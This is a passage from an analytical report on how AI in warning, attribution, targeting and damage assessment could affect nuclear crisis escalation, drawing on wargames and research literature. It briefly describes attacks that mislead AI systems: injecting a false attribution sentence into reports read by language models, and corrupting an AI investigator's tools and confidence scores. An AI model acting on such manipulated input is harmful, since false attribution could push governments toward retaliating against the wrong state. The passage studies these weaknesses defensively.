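| 10% | 10 | 9% |
| 100% | 100 | 1% |

Two programs that read the same satellite image can both mistake the same glint of sunlight for a rocket's flame. Even programs from different companies may make the same mistakes if they were trained on the same labeled pictures. A radar and an infrared satellite are a better pair, because glinting sunlight doesn't cause false alarms on radar. Confirmations from people can also lack independence, for example when three agencies confirm a report that they all got from one source. A commander therefore needs to know where each confirmation came from, which a display can hide if it merges every feed into a single symbol.

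### Who did it

A government that knows it is under attack still has to work out who is responsible. Baliga and colleagues separate three errors: a false alarm, a failure to detect a real attack, and misidentification, in which the government blames the wrong party. In 1998, investigators at first blamed Iraq for intrusions into the Pentagon's computer networks that were carried out by three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. The United States was preparing for possible military action over weapons inspections in Iraq at the time. The intrusions came through Abu Dhabi, and the United States sent a strike team there.

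Iraq was an easy suspect because the two countries were already close to fighting. In the model, a government's belief about who attacked depends on both the technical evidence and how often it expects each suspect to attack. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a government expects 90% of the cyberattacks on it to come from country A and 10% from country B. A uses a certain hacking tool in 80% of its attacks, and B uses it in 5%. After an attack with that tool, the government can be about 99% sure that A did it. If B starts using the tool as often as A does, the tool no longer helps tell them apart, and the government should be only 90% sure, but it will remain 99% sure if it hasn't noticed the copying.

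B now has more reason to attack, since A will take the blame. American authorities say that Russian military intelligence did something similar when it attacked the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea through North Korean internet addresses. Baliga and colleagues find that such imitators are most likely to pose as states that are aggressive or whose attacks are easy to detect and attribute. In a conflict, governments are also most ready to retaliate against these states.

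For an attack that uses AI, *Say Shibboleth* (2026) distinguishes identifying who is behind it from identifying the language model that carries it out and the software that runs the model. In one campaign, the security company Palo Alto Networks identified a DeepSeek model from files that the attacker had exposed by mistake. Identifying the model helps investigators track the same software from one attack to the next, but it doesn't identify a government, because people in any country can use a Chinese model.

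*The Attribution Story of WhisperGate* (Adamov and Carlsson, 2025) is more optimistic. It examines a cyberattack on Ukrainian government bodies in January 2022. Microsoft, ESET and CrowdStrike revised their accounts of the attack over time, and the evidence eventually pointed to a unit of Russian military intelligence. Adamov and Carlsson gave the technical traces to machine-learning classifiers and ChatGPT, and concluded that AI can solve the attribution problem with proper fine-tuning. But they tested only one attack, and they already knew the answer. A government in a crisis would want the software to identify the attacker correctly in the first hours, before the other evidence was in.

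### How sure is the machine?

Attribution software may attach a confidence score to each suspect it names. The score is useful only if it is calibrated, so that judgments scored at 80% are right about 80% of the time. *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma, 2025) found that language models were overconfident and gave inconsistent answers when they extracted facts from 350 real reports on hacking campaigns. The paper warns that an automated system relying on such scores could blame a campaign on a group that probably had no part in it.

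*From Unreliable to Usable* (Qian, 2026) repeated the exercise with newer models. Two cheap models reported average confidence of 80% or more in answers that were right 5% to 32% of the time, and a flagship model, GPT-6.1-Sol, did no better overall. The scoring was strict, since it counted many facts as errors only because they weren't central to the campaign. The models rarely invented anything, and about two-thirds of their errors were names and details that a report mentioned only as background. Such errors are still worrying for attribution, because a group named for comparison could end up on the list of suspects.

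Then Qian added a single sentence with a false attribution. High-confidence judgments flipped in at least 95.6% of the 45 test cases. A separate program that checked the answers had the same weakness because it read the same doctored text, so its agreement added little evidence, as in the bottom rows of the table. These experiments used written reports rather than live intelligence, and an analyst with other sources might catch the false sentence. But they show how easily somebody could mislead such a system. *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools* (2026) describes a method that is even harder to notice, in which an attacker corrupts one of the AI investigator's tools so that it returns plausible but wrong data. The attacker can also tamper with the confidence score.

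The deceiver may be a third party that wants two other states to fight. The Modern War Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War* describes a website's false report in 2016 that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear weapons. Pakistan's defense minister reminded Israel on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. Israel denied the report, and no conflict followed. The report fooled the minister without the use of AI, and he had time to learn that it was false.

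Governments often come under pressure to respond before the evidence is clear, as when a missile fell in Poland in 2022 and early reports blamed Russia. Singer notes that leaders have a documented tendency to fix on the first ideas they hear. In the Cuban missile crisis, US officials raised many of their most dangerous options in the first days and rejected them after hours of argument. Software that attributes attacks quickly could strengthen this tendency. A leader who has no suspect can plausibly say that the investigation continues, but that becomes harder if somebody leaks that the software has identified a country with, say, 87% confidence.

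In the model, the best policy is sometimes to retaliate less after an ambiguous attack, even though a general promise of firmness strengthens deterrence. *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, by the same three researchers, warns that hitting back after every cyberattack risks punishing the wrong party and could escalate into a catastrophic conflict. It recommends acting firmly when the information is good and accepting that some attacks will go unanswered.

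### What did they want?

Knowing who attacked still leaves the question of intent. *Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020) offers a way to approach it by dividing a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction means filling in missing information from the available data, while judgment means deciding what is valuable and which outcomes are worth which risks. In an example from "Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War" in *The National Interest*, software can predict rain, but a person has to decide whether staying dry is worth carrying an umbrella.

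Identifying an attacker is a prediction that investigators can often check later against logs, wreckage or intercepted messages. Intent also has to be predicted, but from much poorer data. Major powers have fought few wars with each other, and their leaders hide their plans and sometimes haven't made up their minds. Deciding how to respond when intent is uncertain takes judgment that sensors can't provide. A government that is 60% sure an attack was deliberate still has to weigh the danger of looking weak against the danger of starting a war.

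Goldfarb and Lindsay expect machines to do best where data are plentiful and goals are clear, as in logistics, and people to keep the advantage in strategy and command, where data are sparse and judgment is hard. For intelligence work, which falls between the two, they recommend that people guide the software and audit its output. The Israeli intelligence chief's mistake in 1973 was one of judgment, and faster detection would probably not have prevented it. Brenner writes that the chief already had ample evidence that Egypt intended to cross the Suez Canal but was certain that it would not dare.

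Goldfarb and Lindsay, however, question the common claim that AI will speed up combat and make inadvertent escalation more likely. Easier prediction makes human judgment more valuable, so they expect armed forces to need more people who can exercise it, and they expect disagreements among those people to slow decisions. They also expect enemies to respond by poisoning data, changing tactics and attacking political unity. Wars might therefore become longer and less decisive.

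This is a good reason to doubt that software will speed up everything. But an armed force may need more judgment and still fail to make time for it, especially in the first hour of a crisis. A poisoned data feed that confuses a long campaign could also produce a false warning on the campaign's first day.

### The case for better detection

Governments have often feared an attack because they could see too little. In theory, better sensors and software should therefore make them calmer. The false-alarm calculation partly supports this, since adding one more independent detector raised the reliability of an alarm from 1% to 91%. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov had to decide for himself whether to believe a false warning of nuclear attack. If more satellites and radars had been checking each other automatically, he might have seen only a notice that one sensor was faulty.

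Earlier warning also gives diplomats more time to act. A government with two days' notice can call the other side, consult its allies and move forces without rushing. SCSP's *AI For Strategic Warning* (2025) cites reports that commercial AI systems predicted events leading up to Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Brenner has doubts about machine judgment but agrees that improving predictions by hours or days would be valuable. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) expects AI to shorten the time for decisions and spread disinformation, but it also says that AI-enabled communication and early-warning tools could offset or even reverse the damage to crisis management if governments deploy them in time.

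Better detection may also prevent attacks. In the model of Baliga and colleagues, reducing false alarms always strengthens deterrence, because the government can respond to a real attack with more confidence and would-be attackers know it. Detecting more attacks also helps if the government can identify the attackers. A state that expects to be identified has less reason to count on someone else being blamed.

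But in the same model, two improvements can backfire. The first is detecting more attacks without being able to identify the attackers, which weakens a government's evidence against every suspect. The second is learning more about one suspect. Suppose US investigators discover a snippet of code that only North Korea uses. If an attack then comes from North Korean servers without the snippet, they may hesitate to blame North Korea, although they would have blamed it before. This gives North Korea more freedom to attack. The finding concerns deterrence and has little bearing on a crisis measured in minutes, but it gives reason to doubt that more information always makes a country safer.

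Brenner also argues that governments react to one another, so a government that mobilizes because of a forecast may provoke the attack it feared. Brenner and SIPRI disagree less than it first appears, because SIPRI also wants several sources and systems that let operators cross-check a warning. Both can accept that good sensors help, but they differ over what governments will do with the minutes the sensors save.

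### Where the saved time goes

Whether faster detection gives leaders more time to think depends largely on what sets the deadline. Suppose a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, staff need 12 minutes to detect and confirm it, and passing on an order takes three. Leaders then have 15 minutes to decide. If software cuts detection and confirmation to four minutes, they have 23. The missile's flight time sets the deadline here, and faster detection doesn't change it, so leaders can spend all eight minutes saved on deliberation.

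The deadline for a decision is less firm when neither side has fired and each fears that the other will strike first. If analysts on both sides need a day to notice preparations for a strike, neither government has to expect a reaction within hours. If software lets both sides notice within an hour, each has to plan for a much faster opponent. Both governments may then decide sooner, in which case the time saved on analysis doesn't give either of them longer to deliberate.

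Waiting is easier for a government with a secure second-strike capability, which is one reason threats to nuclear forces matter so much. Nuclear procedures also affect how long a government can wait. SIPRI notes that Russia and the United States keep some weapons ready to launch within minutes on warning of an attack. France has no such policy, and China and India typically store warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime, so these countries have more time to discover that a warning is mistaken. SIPRI also suggests requiring several people to approve decisions at critical points, which deliberately gives up some of the time saved.

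Armed forces have reasons to use the time saved to act faster instead. In *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, published by the US National Defense University, Annett (2026) argues that AI can speed up commitment, limit an adversary's responses and "compress opportunities for political intervention". Annett also wants direct human control over decisions that risk escalation. Leaving the enemy no time to respond can be good tactics in a war already under way, but in a crisis that began with a false alarm, the enemy's politicians may need that time to discover the mistake and call their forces back.

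A government could reserve the extra time in advance, for example by ordering that no forces go on higher alert because of a machine's warning until a different kind of sensor has confirmed it. In the missile example, the leaders could use five of their eight extra minutes for that check and still have three more than before. But the other side cannot easily see this order. It can see that its opponent now detects movements within minutes, and it has to guess whether the opponent will use the rest of the hour to think or to strike.

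## Theory: tracking, nominating and reassessing targets faster

Truck-mounted nuclear missiles are hard to find when they move, and their owner counts on this to help them survive a first attack. If drones and satellites can follow the trucks for weeks, the owner faces a problem that lasts much longer than a false alarm. A government that thinks it may lose its nuclear weapons has a reason to act early, even though nobody has fired. The target and assess stages carry different dangers because they come into play once a war has begun, when faster target nomination can widen the war and hasty assessment can prolong it.

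### Missiles that survive by moving

Missile silos can't move, and weapons are now accurate enough to destroy them. Geist and Lohn (2018), in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, explain that nuclear powers therefore put missiles on trucks and submarines, which gave them a more secure second-strike capability. A missile truck loses this advantage if the enemy always knows where it is.

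If state A can follow most of state B's launchers, B's generals may warn their leaders during a crisis that A could destroy those launchers that night. Waiting could leave the leaders with nothing to retaliate with, so they feel pressure to "use it or lose it". They might also take smaller steps that make a mistaken launch more likely, such as putting the missiles on high alert or letting local commanders launch them. A's staff see the alert and wonder whether B is about to fire. This escalation is inadvertent if A only meant to keep watch.

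Geist and Lohn drew on three RAND workshops held in 2017, at which specialists in AI and nuclear security tried to look ahead to 2040. They concluded that a tracking system can destabilize a crisis if the other side merely believes it works, and that a system that nearly works may be more dangerous than one that does. The specialists disagreed about whether software could track the launchers. A group made up mostly of nuclear experts thought it could. Another group, which included an expert on programs that learn to produce convincing fakes, expected the launchers' owners to fool the software, though this would reassure the owners only if they trusted their deception to work.

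Conventional weapons make the problem worse, because a threat to bomb launchers with them is more credible than a threat of nuclear attack. SIPRI adds that better tracking might embolden the state that has it. Ukraine has used AI-enabled drones against Russian bomber bases and an early-warning radar, and Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine lists drones among the aerospace attacks that could lead Russia to use nuclear weapons. Russia did not respond to the strikes with nuclear weapons, so an attack on nuclear forces does not always lead to nuclear retaliation. But the "use it or lose it" argument applies to states that fear being disarmed, and Ukraine had no prospect of disarming Russia.

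### From a location to a hit

An attacker also has to hit the truck before it moves. A truck driving at 40 kilometers an hour can be 2 kilometers away after three minutes and 20 after thirty. The area it could be in grows with the square of the time, from about 13 square kilometers to about 1,260, although roads and terrain rule out much of it.

Geist and Lohn report that, in a RAND model of this problem, an attacker with good image recognition would still need three 475-kiloton warheads with a ten-minute flight time to be confident of destroying one launcher. One or two accurate nuclear cruise missiles fired from nearby could do it, and from a few minutes away conventional weapons might be enough. The threat depends heavily on where the attacker puts its weapons. Recognition software has improved greatly since 2018, but this does not shorten a missile's flight time. Moving weapons close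 to the launchers would alarm the other side, and the attacker might have only minutes to strike, which would put it under pressure to do so. Geist and Lohn suggest verifiable agreements to keep such weapons at a distance.

A disarming attack would have to succeed against nearly all the launchers at once. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz doubts that this is practical. The attacker would have to track launchers across a large country, pass their positions to its weapons and hit them before they moved, while the enemy was trying to hide them. He expects an attacker to hesitate because so many things could go wrong.

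Optical satellites need daylight and fairly clear skies, which they get over land about 30% of the time (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024, *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*). Using weather records for 2021, Fetter and Sankaran found that two American submarine bases and two bomber bases would all have been visible at once in only 64 of the year's 8,760 hours.

Radar satellites work at night and through clouds, but they used to cost too much. In 2007 the US Congressional Budget Office studied a system of 21 radar satellites that would have cost at least $66 billion to build and run for 20 years. The system could have produced detailed images of a given area only 20–40% of the time. By 2024 the Finnish company ICEYE had launched 18 small radar satellites at $5–10 million each. Each covers roughly a hundredth as much ground as a satellite in the 2007 study, but Fetter and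 Sankaran think that hundreds or thousands of them could watch the Earth's surface persistently.

Recognizing a mobile launcher may soon be harder than getting a sensor to cover the area it is in. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile missile whose launcher looked like an ordinary semi-truck. Even with the sharpest satellite images, no one could have picked it out among the hundreds of thousands of such trucks on Soviet roads. States may also keep some decoys and disguises out of peacetime exercises, so an attacker can't be confident that its software will work in a war. This doubt should discourage an attack, but the launchers' owner can't tell how doubtful the attacker is.

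Fetter and Sankaran also describe a danger that doesn't require continuous tracking. A state that sees its enemy preparing to move launchers out of their bases may be tempted to strike before they leave. The enemy would be dispersing the launchers to make them safer, but its preparations would briefly make an attack more attractive.

Submarines are harder to follow. A shallow, fast submarine raises waves of 10 to 20 centimeters at the surface, which a radar satellite might detect if its operators already knew where to look. A submarine moving at five knots at a depth of 100 meters leaves no detectable waves. Horowitz considers using underwater drones and sensors to watch narrow passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, but concludes that limited battery power and poor underwater communication would make real-time tracking difficult. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea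 nuclear forces*, points out that the same technologies can protect missile submarines from pursuers.

The hunt could cause a crisis even if it failed. Carnegie Endowment's *Tides of Change* (2018) describes conventionally armed foreign forces, including unmanned craft, trailing Chinese nuclear missile submarines. Beijing would have to decide how to respond to a conventional threat to a nuclear weapon, and might come under pressure to reconsider its no-first-use promise to use nuclear weapons only after a nuclear attack. Its adversaries might then hunt the submarines even harder.

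### A large arsenal and a small one

A state with many warheads can lose most of them and still have enough to retaliate. Glaser (2025), in *The End of MAD?*, introduces a set of articles, including Fetter and Sankaran's, that respond to claims that new technology is making disarming attacks feasible. Under mutual assured destruction (MAD), each side could destroy the other's society even after suffering a first strike. Glaser estimates that tens or low hundreds of warheads would be enough to do that. He concludes that the United States has poor and declining prospects of protecting itself by destroying a major power's nuclear forces, partly because, as the commentary *Variable MADness* summarizes his view, a modest investment in retaliatory forces can offset a very large investment in attacking them.

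His argument is much weaker for small arsenals. In a hypothetical example, one state has 1,000 warheads and another has 20, each warhead on its own launcher. The example assumes that each launcher survives or is destroyed independently of the others.

| Chance that an attack destroys any given launcher | Average survivors out of 1,000 | Average survivors out of 20 | Chance that none of the 20 survives |
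|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | 4 | 1% |
| 90% | 100 | 2 | 12% |
| 95% | 50 | 1 | 36% |
| 99% | 10 | 0.2 | 82% |

If better tracking raises the attacker's success rate from 80% to 95%, the large state still expects to have 50 warheads left, enough for devastating retaliation. The small state's risk of losing everything rises from about 1% to 36%. The attacker would still face a 64% chance that at least one warhead survived, which ought to deter it. Given the same odds, the small state could fear losing its whole arsenal while the attacker fears retaliation from a surviving warhead.

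The independence assumption probably makes the small state's force look safer than it is. Software that can recognize one launcher can usually recognize others of the same type, and a disguise that fails once may fail everywhere. In the extreme case, where all 20 launchers survive or are destroyed together, a 90% success rate means a 90% chance of losing them all. For the same reason, a single good disguise could save the whole force.

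SIPRI similarly distinguishes large, diverse arsenals, which it expects to remain relatively secure, from the smaller forces of states such as India, North Korea and Pakistan. *Just and Unjust Nuclear Deterrence* counts Russia and China, but not North Korea, among the states with secure second-strike forces. However, Carnegie Endowment's *Impact on Strategic Stability* (2018) reported that some Chinese strategists feared a US first strike could disarm China. SIPRI thinks concern about advanced American conventional weapons is probably one reason for China's nuclear build-up. More warheads may make China feel safer, but they also give its rivals a reason to build more.

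### Does confidence make states careful?

Horowitz argues that the more confident a state is in its second-strike capability, the less likely it is to use AI in dangerous ways. AI might offer faster warning or weapons that can stay on patrol for months, but it might also fail, and a government already sure it can retaliate has little reason to take that risk. He cites senior US officials' lack of enthusiasm for putting AI at the core of nuclear operations, and suggests that North Korea or even Pakistan might be more tempted.

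His prediction holds for the two invented arsenals. The large state's leaders can wait out an ambiguous warning because they expect to have dozens of warheads left even if the attack is real. They would gain almost nothing from software that launched missiles automatically. The small state's leaders face a 36% chance of losing all their warheads, so they might consider launching as soon as a warning came in, or automating part of the response in case an attack killed them first.

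Horowitz calls Russia a "large caveat" to his expectation that countries won't build uncrewed nuclear weapons that they can't fully control. Russia has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals in the world, yet it has worked on Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone meant to operate autonomously. Horowitz suggests that Moscow relies more on nuclear weapons because it considers its conventional forces weaker than America's. Geist and Lohn found that Russian military analysts tended to assume that current and future American capabilities posed a dire threat. So what a government believes about its arsenal may matter more than how many warheads it has. That makes Horowitz's claim harder to test, because anyone who infers a government's confidence from its caution will always find that the two go together.

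Horowitz's reassurance covers only how a state runs its own nuclear forces. A confident state can keep AI out of its launch decisions and still use it to track another state's missiles. Geist and Lohn give the example of American interest in tracking a minor nuclear power's mobile launchers, which Russia and China fear could develop into a threat to their own launchers. The confident state then takes little risk with its own weapons but makes another state less confident, and by Horowitz's reasoning the less confident state becomes more likely to take risks.

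Horowitz's case against alarm is persuasive for major powers, which would be hard to disarm in practice. It applies less well to a small nuclear state in a crisis, whose leaders may have only a rough idea of what the other side can see.

### A thousand nominations a day

Once a war has begun, a state that can track more objects can also nominate more of them as targets. The time available to review each nomination depends on how many teams share the work. If 20 teams work in parallel around the clock on a thousand nominations a day, each team receives 50 and has about 29 minutes for each. A single team would have about 86 seconds for each.

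The rate alone is therefore a poor guide to the quality of the review. Keeping 20 teams on duty day and night takes 60 teams working eight-hour shifts. If the force has only 20 teams in total, the time for each nomination falls to just under ten minutes. Nominations may also arrive in bursts. If 500 arrive within two hours and the 20 teams on duty have to keep up, they have less than five minutes for each.

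The average time per nomination can also make a sensible system look careless. If the teams spend 15 minutes on each of 950 routine nominations, they have almost five hours for each of the other 50, but this works only if they can tell which 50 are difficult.

If one commander has to authorize every strike, that step can become another bottleneck. The commander is back to 86 seconds per decision if the teams reject nothing, but has more than 14 minutes if they reject nine nominations out of ten. Anyone judging such a system would need to know the rejection rate and whether the reviewers saw the original images or only the software's summary of them.

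They would also need to know what a review covers. A team can establish in 29 minutes that a warehouse holds ammunition and that no family lives next door. But it may not be instructed to ask how the enemy's government will react, and it sees only its own 50 nominations. Twenty such teams could approve a thousand lawful strikes without anyone having considered their combined effect.

### Longer lists and wider wars

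A longer target list could widen a campaign by giving commanders more to hit. When staff take days to prepare each target, they have to concentrate on the ones that matter most to the government's aim. Software that keeps supplying new targets removes that limit, and the campaign can spread to less important sites or new regions without anyone deciding to expand the war.

A longer target list doesn't necessarily lead to more strikes, however. A force with enough aircraft for 50 strikes a day can't carry out a thousand, and it may use the longer list to choose targets with less risk of escalation. A commander who might otherwise have to bomb a bridge beside a nuclear base to stop enemy supplies could choose another bridge. The risk is greatest when a force has plenty of weapons and measures success by the number of targets struck.

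Some facilities serve both nuclear and conventional forces. SIPRI notes that American early-warning satellites look for both nuclear and conventional missile attacks. It also notes that a cyberattack on such a space system could lead its owner to respond as if its nuclear deterrent were under attack. An officer trying to weaken conventional missile defenses would see the same system as an ordinary military target.

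More nominations mean more chances to miss such a connection. Suppose one nomination in 200 is a facility that also serves nuclear forces, and reviewers recognize nine out of ten of these. At 50 nominations a day, they miss one about every 40 days. At 1,000 a day, they miss one about every two days, even if they review each nomination just as carefully.

Faster targeting can also lead to strikes that contradict a government's political signals. A government might announce that it will spare power stations to show that it wants to negotiate. If the new instruction takes two days to reach the software and the review teams, they will have processed 2,000 nominations under the old one, compared with 100 in the slower campaign. If aircraft then bomb a power station, the enemy has to decide whether the government lied or its instruction arrived too late. Staff could search the list and remove the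 power stations, quickly if the software is good, but somebody has to remember to do it before the aircraft take off.

### The triage trap

No commander can study a thousand nominations, so a person or a program has to rank them. Eli Talbert (2026), a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, calls the resulting problem the "triage trap". *The Triage Trap* describes a commander whose aircraft have only minutes of fuel left when the software highlights a single building. The commander can approve or refuse the strike, but the software has already filtered out the other possible targets and competing interpretations of the evidence.

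Talbert distinguishes the triage trap from automation bias, in which the commander can see the alternatives. In the triage trap the alternatives never appear, so telling the commander to be more skeptical does little good, because a skeptical commander can refuse to strike the building on the screen but can't choose a bridge that isn't shown.

Software that ranks targets could lead to escalation if its formula leaves out a target's role in nuclear command. Suppose the software scores each target by multiplying its military value by the chance of destroying it. A command bunker worth 10 points, with an 80% chance of success, scores 8. A bridge worth 7 points, with a 90% chance, scores 6.3. The software ranks the bunker first, even though the bunker also relays orders to nuclear forces. A commander who knew this and saw both targets might well choose the bridge.

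Human staffs have always filtered information for commanders too, but a commander can ask a staff officer what other options there were. Software can provide this information only if its designers made it keep the rejected options and the reasons for rejecting them. For certain decisions, Talbert would require systems to show alternative targets and explicit uncertainty, even if this slows them down. He also suggests hiding the software's confidence score until the analyst has recorded a first judgment, and having the person who authorizes a strike give a one-sentence reason for it.

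Talbert's evidence is thin, consisting mainly of reported cases and a training exercise. In the exercise, software monitoring a hotel's cameras lost a man who had lowered his head and put on a simple disguise. The software gave that camera feed a lower priority, and an analyst found the man only by rewinding the footage and recognizing his uneven walk. Talbert offers the exercise as an illustration rather than proof, but it shows how an enemy could exploit the software's ranking by making real threats look unimportant and decoys look important.

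Newer software could do more of this filtering before anyone sees a nomination. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) examines agents based on language models, which can plan a task, direct sensors and decide when they have enough evidence. In one example, a radar measures a vehicle at 45 miles an hour and a camera measures it at 38. An agent may reasonably conclude that both sensors detected the same vehicle. If it is wrong, it has recorded two vehicles as one, and the officer who reviews the nomination has no reason to ask about the second.

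Davidovic argues that such agents make human judgment ineffectual in the parts of the kill chain they handle, and that armed forces can't justify using them there for lethal purposes. She acknowledges that it is unclear how far these uses have progressed, but the US Department of Defense's January 2026 AI strategy calls for agents in battle management, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Her conclusion may be too sweeping for an agent that keeps the original data and lets an officer reopen its decisions. But reopening decisions takes time, and saving time is a large part of the agent's appeal.

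### Did the strike work?

Assessment has received much less attention in the debate about escalation, but a simple argument suggests that assessment errors could contribute to it. If an assessment wrongly indicates that a target survived, the commander has a reason to strike it again. The commander believes the second strike only finishes the first, but the enemy, who knows the target was already destroyed, may see a heavier attack or an attempt to kill the rescue crews.

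A calculation shows how quickly such strikes can add up. Suppose that a force keeps striking each target until an assessment reports it destroyed, and that each strike has an 80% chance of destroying an intact target. With perfect assessment, 100 targets take an average of 125 strikes. Now suppose that assessments report a share *f* of destroyed targets as intact, with a fresh chance of error each time. The average number of unnecessary strikes per target is

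*f* / (1 − *f*).

If *f* is 20%, that comes to a quarter of an extra strike per target, or 25 extra strikes on 100 targets. If *f* is 50%, it comes to 100 extra strikes. The errors may also repeat. A bunker that has burned out inside but is undamaged outside will look intact to the same camera every time, and the strikes will continue until somebody overrules the assessment or sends a different sensor.

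Software can also make the opposite error and report that a strike destroyed a launcher that survived. Nobody then orders another strike, and the enemy may even interpret the pause as restraint. But the attacker may take greater risks, believing the enemy can no longer retaliate. If the enemy has a small nuclear force, this error could be worse than wasting a hundred bombs.

Good evidence about damage often arrives late. An optical satellite that can see the ground only 30% of the time will frequently miss the hours after a strike, and enemy air defenses may keep drones away. A commander who can strike again in half an hour but must wait until morning for a clear picture might act on the software's estimate from partial data. If the target is a launcher that could fire within the hour, the commander may decide to hit it again even if there is only a 30% chance that it survived.

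### Time to hold back

Rapid restrikes can also take away the enemy's chance to show restraint. A government that has just lost a missile base has to find out what happened, decide whether to retaliate and, if it chooses not to, tell the attacker. If this takes six hours and the attacker strikes again every hour, five more strikes land before the attacker gets the message, and by then the government may have decided to retaliate after all.

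An attacked state's silence while its leaders decide how to respond is hard to interpret. The leaders might be holding back, have lost contact with their forces or be preparing a large response. An attacker that expects the worst has a reason to keep striking. If it hits a base again just after the leaders decided to hold their fire, they may conclude that restraint gets them nothing.

This matters most in a limited exchange that both sides might still want to end. In a full-scale war neither side expects a pause after each strike, and pausing would let the enemy repair its runways and move its launchers. Even in a limited exchange a pause is risky, because a launcher that survived the first strike can drive away or fire. Better assessment would reduce that risk. A commander who learns within minutes that the launcher has burned has no military reason to strike it again, and can give the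 other government its six hours.

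## Experiments: wargames, simulated crises and tests of human approval

Both arguments lead to predictions about crises between well-armed states, which are rare and leave few public records, so researchers have staged artificial ones. Some ask officials and officers to play a wargame, a mock conflict in which people make the decisions and a set of rules or a referee determines the results. Others have language models play the leaders of nuclear powers, or give people a quick military task and see whether they accept a machine's advice. To help decide between the two arguments, an experiment would have to change the speed or automation of one stage of the kill chain and then measure escalation. Most existing experiments do only one of these two things.

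### Fast weapons at the wargame table

RAND came closest to staging a flash war, in a wargame described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). Players fought a conventional conflict with forces that included autonomous systems and could choose how much autonomy to give them. The speed of these systems led to inadvertent escalation. The result is relevant mainly to the engage stage.

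The players also used the autonomy settings to signal resolve and commitment. This is some evidence against Horowitz's view that leaders dislike giving up control, because these players found it useful to give some up. If governments did the same, they would have less control over their weapons when a crisis was at its worst. But wargame players don't face the consequences of a misfire, so they may give up control more readily than a real commander would.

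RAND calls the report exploratory. A single game can't show whether the same players would have avoided escalation with slower weapons. RAND also expects machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that the other side wants to de-escalate. Slow machines could misread signals too, so one game can't separate the effects of speed from those of misunderstanding.

### Not knowing what the enemy's software can do

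The games in CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* were more controlled. CSIS, a Washington research institute, ran two tabletop exercises in early 2023 with 29 players, each with at least ten years of experience in national security. The players made decisions for the fictional Green State, whose ally was in a maritime dispute with Purple State. Green and Purple both had a nuclear second-strike capability. Purple's moves followed a script that escalated the crisis whatever the players did.

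CSIS randomly divided the players into two groups and gave them the same briefing, except that one group learned how capable Purple's AI was, while the other knew that Purple used AI but not how well or for what.

In the first round, each player picked three responses from a menu of 24, which ranged from diplomacy to military moves. The groups did not differ significantly in the kinds of response they chose or in the average strength of those responses. In the second round, Purple's cruise missiles hit an airfield and a naval base, killing four of Green's military advisers. The players then chose a military response and which part of Purple's network to attack, such as its sensors, communications or weapons. The groups' choices again did not differ significantly.

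The groups' choices diverged in the third round, after Purple used conventional weapons against Green's satellites, early-warning radars and air bases. Players who knew about Purple's AI chose limited strikes, while those who didn't know chose a stronger conventional response. The two groups gave similar estimates of the risk of nuclear escalation.

The games tested the effect of not knowing about a rival's software. CSIS takes the results as evidence against the view that AI is inherently escalatory, but the design doesn't support that conclusion, because Purple had AI in both groups and no group faced a faster version of it. CSIS recommends that future games compare different levels of AI, including none. The sample was also too small to rule out important differences. If the 29 players split about evenly, roughly 25% of one group and 75% of the other would have to choose yes on a yes-or-no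 choice for a standard test to detect the difference four times out of five.

The players' discussions provide more evidence about the early stages of the kill chain. Both groups wanted to send more surveillance to find out what Purple was doing, although they worried that Purple's software might mistake this for preparation to attack. Some feared that cutting Purple's communications would leave its software working from old data and giving worse advice. The players were also willing to slow their own operations to make time for diplomacy. This supports the view that experienced people will use extra time to think, at least when their side has a second-strike capability, as Green did.

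### A misfire near Taiwan

Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, ran a larger game with 214 national security experts in 48 teams. The teams advised the US president in a fictional crisis in 2026, in which a crowd of small Chinese militia vessels faced an American aircraft carrier and its escorts near the Taiwan Strait. They first had to recommend a response and set rules of engagement for a new AI-enabled weapon. The researchers randomly told each team that the weapon's accuracy was high or low, and that its crew had received extensive or little training.

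Neither fact had a significant effect on the recommendations. If officials would give an inaccurate weapon the same permissions as an accurate one, that is worrying. But each comparison had about 24 teams on each side, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

In the second move, the president had used the weapon regardless of the teams' advice, and it had misfired and killed members of the Chinese militia. Some teams then faced a China that wanted to escalate and others a China that wanted to preserve the status quo, and this changed their responses. The teams' own inclinations also seem to have mattered. Teams that chose aggressive actions in the first move did so again in the second 94% of the time, compared with 65% for teams that began with de-escalatory ones.

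The misfire is an accident at the engage stage, so the game tests the step from a clash to a wider war. The game is consistent with Scharre's view that whether a clash spreads depends largely on how leaders read the other side. It provides little evidence about flash war itself, because the researchers varied the weapon's accuracy but not its speed, and the weapon fired at crewed boats rather than at another autonomous weapon that could shoot back.

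### Robots as bait

RAND's other experiment treated automation at different stages of the kill chain as separate capabilities. For *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020) adapted a commercial board game about a battle between American and Russian companies, units of perhaps 100 to 200 soldiers. Their rules covered remotely operated and fully autonomous robotic combat vehicles, which relate to the engage stage, and vehicles whose software gave the crew a better picture of their surroundings, which relates to finding and fixing targets. Participants played one baseline game and one with AI.

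The experiment was designed to test how well the units fought. Nobody played a government that might widen the war, so it did not measure escalation. Two of its findings are still relevant. Remotely operated vehicles had weaknesses that the enemy could easily exploit, and the rules allowed for countermeasures such as jamming, which gives an army a reason to do without the remote operator. Players also used the robotic vehicles as armed scouts, and often as bait. This is sensible in a battle, but in a crisis it would invite the other side to fire first.

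### Do people catch the machine's mistakes?

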